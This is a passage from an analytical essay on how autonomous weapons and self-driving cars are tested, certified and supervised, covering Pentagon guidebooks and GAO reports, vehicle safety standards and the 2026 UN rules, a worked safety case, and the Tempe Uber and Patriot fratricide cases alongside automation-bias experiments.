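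This guidebook doesn't cover systems that follow only human-written rules, which it treats as ordinary software. It also leaves much of the testing of generative AI to future editions. That is the most important omission for Cummings, who wants a moratorium on generative AI in weapon control.

The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It describes their requirements as often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It also notes that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A pilot who sees a school bus can hold fire even if nobody tested for school buses, but an autonomous weapon can hold fire only if its makers prepared it well enough.

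Much of the guidebook's advice concerns getting more evidence from each trial. Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes real equipment with simulation. For example, testers might fly one real drone while software simulates a dozen companions and an enemy jammer. They can also try the software on a cheap substitute vehicle before installing it in the weapon. Automated searches help them look for the conditions under which performance suddenly drops, which usually teaches them more than another success under easy conditions. They also use what the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation to record the system's internal processing as well as its actions. From these records, testers could learn that a drone hit the correct vehicle because it recognised the shadow of a nearby tree, and would know not to trust it elsewhere even though it passed the trial.

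The guidebook also recommends adversarial testing and runtime monitors, as engineers do for cars. It then advises testers to combine all their results into a structured argument that the system is trustworthy. But the guidebook "is not a directive", so programmes can disregard its advice more easily than an order.

### How the process works in practice

On 14 October 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, published its survey of ten military AI projects. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their system in operations, according to KJZZ, which at least shows that their teams had looked for them. More worrying, four officials reported requirements that did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The 2023 directive requires monitoring for autonomous and semi-autonomous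 weapons, though not all ten projects were weapons and some were at an early stage.

Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent across all projects. In the survey, the GAO also relied on officials' own answers and did not check any test results.

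The GAO found that 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026, Military Times (2026) reported. In February, the division of the Pentagon's central AI staff in charge of the work had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought more hiring unlikely during a reorganisation. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told the GAO that closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time.

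This division's vacancies leave project teams with fewer experts to ask, and officials told the GAO that they wanted more such help. The vacancies do not show that anyone skipped a test, because the division does not test weapons. The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to fill the staffing gap and give the council a charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, compared the Pentagon's policies for testing weapons in general with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, use detailed digital models and keep asking users for feedback. MeriTalk reports that the policies for the Pentagon's two most expensive routes for buying weapons largely lacked these practices, although its policies for software and urgent purchases contained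 some of them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the last one, on continuous user feedback, arguing that its policy already covered this.

The report was mainly about buying weapons faster and did not single out AI, but, like the two guidebooks, it emphasized early involvement and repeated testing. In 2025, the Pentagon was therefore advising testers of AI to work in ways that its binding policies for most weapons spending did not require. The GAO's comparison also weakens Hegseth's argument that oversight causes delay, since the companies it studied were fast partly because they found faults early.

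In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office responsible for operational testing that would leave it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that some of its work was redundant. The office still has the same duty to test, but fewer people now have to judge more systems, and autonomous systems need more analysis than most.

Project Agincourt, the effort to prepare for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, could also change who does the testing. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems would handle developmental testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. This arrangement has some merit, because soldiers who will use a weapon often notice problems that engineers miss.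 But the task force would also have to deploy the weapons it tests, so it may be reluctant to report that one isn't ready. A strong independent test office would be the natural check on it.

Hegseth plans to test systems in combat "when possible", but it is unclear whether such tests would first need the second senior review. The directive requires that review before fielding, which it defines as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". Attacking a real enemy looks like operational use, but a programme manager in a hurry might call it an experiment, and the definition does not clearly rule that out.

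Few test failures become public. Reuters reported in August 2025 that, in a Navy trial off California that year, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The failure was in software and control at sea, and the boats were not choosing targets, so it is little evidence of how well weapons recognise people or vehicles. Tests are meant to find failures like this one, and outsiders would most like to know whether the Navy changed the boats afterwards and repeated the trial.

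### Whether the directive is the missing standard

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Few products of any kind need two rounds of approval from three officials of that rank. The rules also require a new review when the environment or the targets change, which addresses a real weakness of learned systems. Critics would be wrong to say that the Pentagon has no rules for testing autonomous weapons.

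The directive does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and programmes must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing research priorities, which include new test methods and "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The Pentagon therefore treated the thresholds as unsettled. One programme could stop after 59 faultless trials and another after 3,000, and both could claim to have complied.

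No single limit would suit every weapon. When a missile is seconds from a ship, holding fire may kill the crew, so the navy may reasonably accept more false alarms than an army patrolling a town. This is a good reason not to write one number into the directive, but the directive could still require each programme to state its own limit for each set of conditions before testing begins, and then report whether the weapon met it.

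Little public evidence shows how strict the reviews are. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a senior official said the process had started but would not give details. The prospect of a review may have discouraged people from proposing reckless weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted. Outsiders can't tell, because the Pentagon has not published a case in which reviewers rejected a weapon or sent it back for more tests.

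The directive is also limited to weapons, so software that recommends targets to an officer can fall outside it even if the officer nearly always agrees. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. The testing rules would then apply to systems such as Project Maven, but a smaller test office would have much more to examine.

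Other countries have not set a stricter standard. By late 2024, 58 states, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia, had endorsed a US-sponsored declaration on the military use of AI. It commits them politically to "appropriate and rigorous testing" within each system's defined uses and throughout its life, but lets each government choose the tests and thresholds. According to the Pentagon's autonomy guidebook, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not endorsed the declaration. A commander facing these four countries' weapons has no public basis for estimating how often the weapons would fire by mistake.

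## Safety standards and what they ask a maker to show

The third premise in the critics' argument is that no agreed standard makes up for the weakness of tests. Engineers have several agreed ways of working on vehicles, so the premise is false for vehicles if those count as standards. It is close to true if a standard means an agreed level of safety that every self-driving car must reach.

A performance standard sets a measurable result that a product must achieve. The US brake standard, for example, requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres under stated conditions, regardless of how the brakes are designed. A process standard sets how a maker must work and document that work, such as by listing hazards, rating them and recording how engineers dealt with each. Two companies can follow the same process standard faithfully and still sell cars that differ greatly in safety.

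A performance standard needs a common pass mark as well as a common test procedure. Suppose two companies drive their cars towards the same dummy pedestrians on the same track, but one passes a car that stops in 90 per cent of runs and the other requires 99.9 per cent. Outsiders who see the results can compare the two cars, but a passenger who knows only that a car passed its maker's test can't tell how reliably it stops.

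### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a broken sensor or a programming error in the steering. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, for harm that people would find hard or impossible to prevent). The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter design and checking. The standard uses a table to assign these levels, but adding the three ratings gives the same result, from 7 for level A to 10 for level D.

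Removing the driver can raise the level assigned to a fault. Suppose a steering fault could kill someone (severity 3) in situations that arise on almost every trip (exposure 4), but drivers could easily correct it (controllability 1). The scores total 8, which is level B. With nobody at the wheel, the controllability score rises to 3 and the total to 10, which is level D. For level D, the target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, could just meet that target and have one such failure about every seven years.

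ISO 21448 covers harm that happens without a fault, as when a Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus in 2023 because its software wrongly estimated where the bus ended. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, a term NHTSA used in July 2026 about cars that get in the way of emergency crews. Engineers deal with the hazardous situations they know about by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives, and they look for others through tests and road driving. The company chooses and justifies its own criterion for ending the search. If it drives a million miles without meeting a new kind of hazardous situation, the rate of new kinds could still be as high as three per million miles, by the same formula that applies to deaths.

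UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the maker must address each relevant item or explain why it doesn't apply. The lists help because a maker may not have thought of everything that could go wrong. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but the maker chooses the tests and the acceptable level of risk.

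ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the two ISO standards to components that use machine learning. Engineers have to state what the learned part must do, specify what its training and test data must contain, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. For the Cruise car, they would have had to ask whether the data included enough articulated buses. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It sets no minimum accuracy for recognising pedestrians.

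Companies follow all four voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it, and none of the four sets an overall level of driving safety.

### A safety case for one left turn

Suppose a robotaxi has to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, which engineers call an unprotected left turn. Its maker claims that on mapped city streets the car makes such turns without unreasonable risk. To make the claim checkable, the maker defines this as fewer than one collision in 100,000 turns. A much simplified safety case might look like this:

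| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles at least 150 metres away | Recorded drives and track tests | The recordings contain few motorcycles at dusk |
| It starts only if the next vehicle is at least 7 seconds away | A proof that the planner obeys this rule, given accurate predictions | The software wrongly predicts that an oncoming car will turn off |
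| It clears the oncoming lanes within 5 seconds | Timed turns on real streets | Someone steps onto the crossing at the exit, and the car stops across the oncoming lane |
| It still clears the lanes if a part fails during the turn | Tests in which engineers disable one part at a time | One electrical fault disables two parts |
| Its real collision rate is below the limit | 300,000 turns without a collision | An update changed the software halfway through |

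The argument can fail even if every sub-claim is true. An oncoming car at 40 mph takes 8.4 seconds to cover 150 metres, so the robotaxi detects it in time to apply its 7-second rule. A car at 55 mph takes only 6.1 seconds, so if it is just out of detection range when the robotaxi sets off, it will arrive about one second after the lanes are clear, instead of two. The argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that nobody approaches at more than about 48 mph, the speed at which a car covers 150 metres in 7 seconds.

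A maker may also assume, without saying so, that failures are independent. If the cameras and the radar each miss one oncoming vehicle in 1,000, the maker might multiply the two rates and claim that both miss only one in a million. But a parked lorry can block both. If that happens at one turn in 10,000, the true rate is about a hundred times the claimed rate.

The Cruise crash of June 2022 would have contradicted this safety case at two points, because the software wrongly predicted the oncoming car's path and the robotaxi then stopped partway through its turn. Engineers could at least have used the case to identify which evidence had failed. A real safety case has far more parts than this one. If it relies on 20 independent sub-claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is false.

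### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice on the same requirements because countries belong to two separate agreements. Parties to a 1958 agreement adopted them as UN Regulation No. 185. More than half of the 62 parties took part in that vote and were unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, approved the requirements as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The European Union, Japan and Britain also supported the rules.

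The rules apply to Level 3 and above, so they exclude driver assistance. NHTSA divides the global regulation's requirements into six groups, starting with the driving task. The car must detect and respond to whatever matters for its driving, obey traffic rules and not cause collisions. It must also react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, according to Consumer Reports' comment on the draft (2026). These last two requirements cover blocked fire engines and stranded cars, which crash rates don't measure.

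The requirements on users deal mainly with handing over control. A car that depends on a person to take over must first check that the person is awake and correctly seated. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

The maker must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the cars leave service, with regular internal and external audits. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. Credibility matters because Gao and colleagues found that a driving model's pass rate could depend heavily on the simulator.

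The remaining requirements are a safety case and monitoring after deployment. Authorities review the safety case, and the draft allowed but did not require them to run their own tests. Once the cars are in service, the maker must promptly notify authorities of critical events and report periodically on wider trends. The cars must also carry a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed in May 2026, that would require the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

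### How safe the UN rules require a car to be

The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in it. The text contains some numbers, such as a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table on fallback manoeuvres, but these cover technical details and don't set an overall level of safety. The late changes that GlobalAutoRegs lists were mostly renumbering and edits to the sections on fallback and data recording.

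The UN's global rules for automated vehicles create a common procedure for arguing that a car is safe, but each maker can argue for a different pass mark. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the texts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir therefore seems too generous in praising the rules' "uniform performance requirements and testing" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

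A proposed passage for the official guidance would let makers explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. One approach is to model a reference driver, much as Waymo did for the Santa Monica crash.

Small choices in how a competent and careful driver is modelled can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, and the modelled driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 1 second stops after about 26 metres, short of the pedestrian, while one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 19 mph. A robotaxi that hits the pedestrian at 10 mph does worse than the first driver but better than the second, and either driver could plausibly count as competent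 and careful.

### Whom the UN rules bind

Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, mainly those where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale (type approval). The CTV News report quotes an official of the drafting body who expects it to enter into force in January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, but the official's date is more specific and seems more reliable.

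Once one country approves a car, the others that apply the regulation must accept the approval. This saves makers from repeating the process in each country, but a lenient or inexperienced authority could approve a poor safety case on behalf of them all. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's rules on the competence of authorities would also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. Britain answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. A Swiss official might therefore have to rely on a foreign colleague's judgment of a safety case thousands of pages long.

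The global regulation has a weaker legal effect. A country that belongs to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a domestic process to adopt some or all of the regulation, and must give written notice if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The US vote therefore did not change American law, and Sidley thought the United States almost certainly wouldn't copy the text into its regulations. China told the drafting group in January that its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

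The drafters' follow-on group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. The agenda for its first meeting, in The Hague in December 2026, includes how to assess competent and careful driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This work could still produce a common pass mark, but nobody has committed to one.

### The American attempt at a performance standard

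On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. Its task is harder than the UN's because American law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Under American self-certification, makers declare that they comply and regulators check afterwards, so a maker must be able to work out for itself whether its car passes.

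American courts have enforced the requirement that safety standards be stated in objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent an airbag rule back to the regulator because the specifications for the crash-test dummy were too loose to give repeatable results. A requirement to "drive as well as a careful human" is far looser than those specifications.

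Some driving behaviour is easy to define objectively. NHTSA could require a car to stop at least a stated distance from a school bus with its red lights flashing, and anyone could check this with a tape measure. The agency has plenty of such cases to start from. For example, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026).

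Learned driving software makes even these tests difficult. If NHTSA publishes every detail of a test, companies can train their cars to pass it without making them safer in other situations. But if it varies the details even slightly, the same car may pass one version and fail another, as the models in Gao and colleagues' simulations did.

A test could handle this by varying conditions at random within published limits and requiring a certain number of successes, but chance would then affect the result. If a test required 59 successes in 59 runs, which is enough to support a claim of 95 per cent reliability, a car that is 99.9 per cent reliable would still fail about 6 per cent of the time. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants a maker to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, which is impossible with a test of this kind.

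The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, also wants objective measures. Its comments on the UN draft objected that the "competent and careful" driver has no measurable baseline and that process rules do not create a minimum level of safety (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). Critics make the same complaints but draw a different conclusion. The Alliance proposed relying for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. But it also quoted NHTSA's admission in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist".

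In July 2026, the rulemaking was still at an early stage. NHTSA planned to ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" a car should have and how to test them. It hoped to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until it does, robotaxis in the United States have to meet federal standards for parts such as brakes and tyres, but no federal standard covers how they drive.

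### Who checks the maker's argument

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to deploy the car, so its engineers may look for evidence that the car is safe and stop once they have enough. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless an independent party evaluates them.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The people working on it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and their work had become a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case, and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, had accepted it too readily.

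Independent assessors are the usual proposal for catching the maker's bias. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, and the UN draft required an independent review as well as examination by an authority. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that the draft didn't specify what qualifications reviewers needed or whether they could work for the maker. It wanted to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company, partly to protect trade secrets. It also claimed that no country's authorities yet have the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. The industry has an interest in lighter review, but if this claim is even roughly right, some early approvals will depend heavily on trust.

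The Nimrod case suggests that an assessor's independence isn't enough. An assessor who reads only the evidence the maker selected can check whether the argument is consistent but may never learn about a failed test. Giving assessors the raw test records and letting them choose some of the scenarios would help more. The maker should also set its pass marks before testing, so that it can't lower them after a bad result.

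Monitoring gives a further check by testing the predictions in a safety case. In the left-turn example, the maker could count how often oncoming cars exceed 48 mph. If this happens at one turn in 50, but the safety case was based on it never happening, the maker should restrict the turn or improve the sensors without waiting for a collision. Monitoring works well for common events, but a prediction about a rare disaster may not be proved wrong until the disaster happens.

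### Standards for weapons

Armed forces have also published safety standards, which mostly concern weapons that crash, explode or fire by accident. NATO's STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for large unmanned aircraft, but it doesn't cover the release of weapons or any flight whose course the crew can't predict. An air force could therefore certify a drone as fit to fly without learning anything about whom it would attack. NATO's AOP-52 gives guidance on the safety of software in munitions, and Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 requires a safety case for military systems.

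The US military standard MIL-STD-882E comes closer to addressing the critics' concern because it rates software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. Its highest category covers software that acts without giving anyone a chance to prevent an accident. Software in this category needs the most rigorous analysis and testing if its failure could kill someone. Like ISO 26262, MIL-STD-882E is a process standard. It requires more work on a more autonomous weapon, but neither it nor the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a maximum rate of attacks on civilians.

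NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and the ability to switch a system off. In 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to put the principles into practice. NATO doesn't appear to have since published a pass mark for autonomous weapons.

A safety standard for autonomous weapons would be hard to write. The UN's vehicle rules can use human drivers as a reference, because the police record their crashes, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a competent and careful soldier attacks the wrong target. A public pass mark might also help an enemy. If a weapon had to hold fire whenever its recogniser's confidence was below 99 per cent, an enemy would know how good a disguise had to be. Governments could avoid this by publishing the test procedure and keeping the thresholds secret.

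Carmakers wanted common rules so they could sell the same car in many countries. Rival armies have no similar reason to agree on rules, but allied armies do, because their soldiers may come within range of each other's weapons in a joint operation.

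## Relying on a human supervisor when the machine cannot be certified

If testing cannot show that a machine is safe, its owner can still put a person in charge of it. The Pentagon says it does this with AI that recommends targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Hegseth telling senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Makers of driver assistance do much the same when they leave the driver responsible for whatever the car does. This approach works only if the person can catch the machine's mistakes.

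### Three ways of being in charge

A person can approve each action before the machine takes it (human in the loop), watch the machine and stop it if necessary (human on the loop), or set limits on it beforehand.

| Form of supervision | On the road | In armed forces | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Remote assistant who confirms that a waiting robotaxi may proceed | Operator who authorises each shot | The machine waits |
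| Watching, with power to stop | Assisted driver, or safety driver in a test car | Supervisor of an automatic missile defence | The machine carries on |
| Setting limits beforehand | Manager who decides where and when robotaxis run | Commander who sets the area, period and targets | The machine carries on within the limits |

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they notice the machine's error, understand it, have time to act and have the authority to do so. If each condition holds for nine errors out of ten, independently of the others, all four hold for 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and the supervisor cannot stop the remaining third. A commander who sets limits beforehand has to foresee the errors, because there might be no one watching when they happen.

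Supervisors can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### The Tempe collision of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its automated driving system was still in development, so Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

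| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down, then looks up at about 1 second |
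| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began.

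The safety driver had full authority, since she could take control at any moment by braking or steering. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. But the safety driver was streaming a video on her phone, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down. The alert could not substitute for her attention, because nobody can react to a sound and stop a car in 0.2 seconds.

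The investigators named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but they also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully than they should. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without harm. Uber filmed its safety drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact.

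After the crash, the NTSB wanted federal officials to check that companies testing such cars had plans with "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement", The Nation (Thailand) reported. Companies would then have had to explain how they knew that their operators were paying attention.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The Patriots attacked only 11 targets in that campaign, including these two friendly aircraft.

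*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both shootings. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, led the Army's efforts to improve the crews' vigilance afterwards. The system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

This precaution failed when radio interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only meant to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode a launcher fires as soon as it is ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the Patriot's missile homed in on the F-18.

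The officer could have aborted the missile in flight, and an army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. But the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they were attacking an aircraft. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system's maker, Raytheon, has described the Patriot as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override". The Patriot had that override in both cases, but both aircraft were still lost.

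The general in charge of air defence asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also complained of their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Hawley reports that the army had encouraged that trust by teaching crews to rely on the system without question, and that it cut their training after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 working paper.

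After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force insisted on authorising every Patriot shot. This gave people more control, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Hawley thinks the change effectively took the Patriots out of action, and that this did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. He accepts that defending against a large missile attack requires near-autonomous operation.

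Both cases are old, and neither system used today's AI. But in 2017 Hawley reported that crews testing new Patriot software still made mistakes similar to those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, after participants answered, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. The researchers decided at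 random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Moderate knowledge of AI may therefore make people overconfident in it. Some of the advice was right, so these figures don't measure how often it misled people.

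When the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, participants followed a human most often, but when the adviser was said to be still undergoing testing, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. The second result matters more for machines that nobody can certify.

Future officers seem to do better. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where careful participants could work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public.

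Those percentages make both groups look better than they were, because they include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. When the AI was wrong, its recommendation led cadets to abandon a correct answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably exaggerates their distrust. If only half of the trials had correct advice, the cadets kept their original answers in nearly nine out of ten of those, probably because most had already answered correctly, as they had in 77 per cent of practice rounds.

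The cadets' training may not explain the whole difference, because they were American volunteers, while the comparison group came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. The exercise took only about 12 minutes and tested whether people accept bad advice, not whether they notice that a machine has missed something. It is therefore better evidence about officers checking recommended targets than about a Patriot crew near the end of a quiet night.

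More reliable machines can make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in one decision out of 100 and its supervisor catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, leaving one uncaught mistake in every 1,000 decisions. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half of the mistakes, leaving one in every 2,000. That is an improvement, but an engineer who assumed the supervisor would stay equally alert would have predicted one in 10,000.

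Better design can help human supervisors. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people think critically and check the machine's answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

### Drivers and remote assistants

The NTSB found that drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause crashes of cars using driver assistance in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Companies' more recent crash reports to NHTSA don't show how well drivers supervise these systems, because they leave out cases where the driver corrected the system in time to prevent a crash. To measure supervision, researchers would need to know how often the systems made dangerous mistakes and how many of these the drivers corrected.

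Robotaxi companies have replaced the safety driver with remote staff. At the time of the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had roughly 36 cars for each remote assistant. The assistants could not watch every car continuously, so they mostly relied on the cars to request help. The software therefore has to detect when it needs help. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi lost track of a woman underneath it, and a car that has made this error may not request help before driving on.

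Remote assistants also need more time to respond than a safety driver does. They can help a car that has stopped at a dark traffic signal, but they could hardly have prevented the Tempe collision, where even an attentive driver had only a few seconds. Waymo's assistants therefore help its cars judge unusual situations, but they don't make up for poor emergency braking.

### Judgment and control over weapons

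The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners generally ask for "meaningful human control" instead. Human Rights Watch is among them, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The two phrases mean different things, and neither has an agreed test.

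A commander can exercise all of their judgment before an attack begins. Suppose a commander sends a drone with no radio link to attack any radar it finds in a stretch of desert over the next two hours. If the commander has good reason to think that only enemy radars are there, the level of judgment may well be appropriate. Control, however, suggests that somebody can still affect the attack once it is under way. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sharkey's 2019 account of meaningful human control requires the power to suspend an attack, which the commander would not have without a radio link.

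Meaningful human control is therefore usually the stricter idea, but it requires more than the power to stop an attack, which the Patriot crews had. Hawley recalls that air defence systems had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. He found that in practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the controls. A useful definition would have to cover what the person knows and how long they have to decide, but requiring several minutes of reflection for every shot would rule out most missile defence.

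### The Washington hearing on AI targeting

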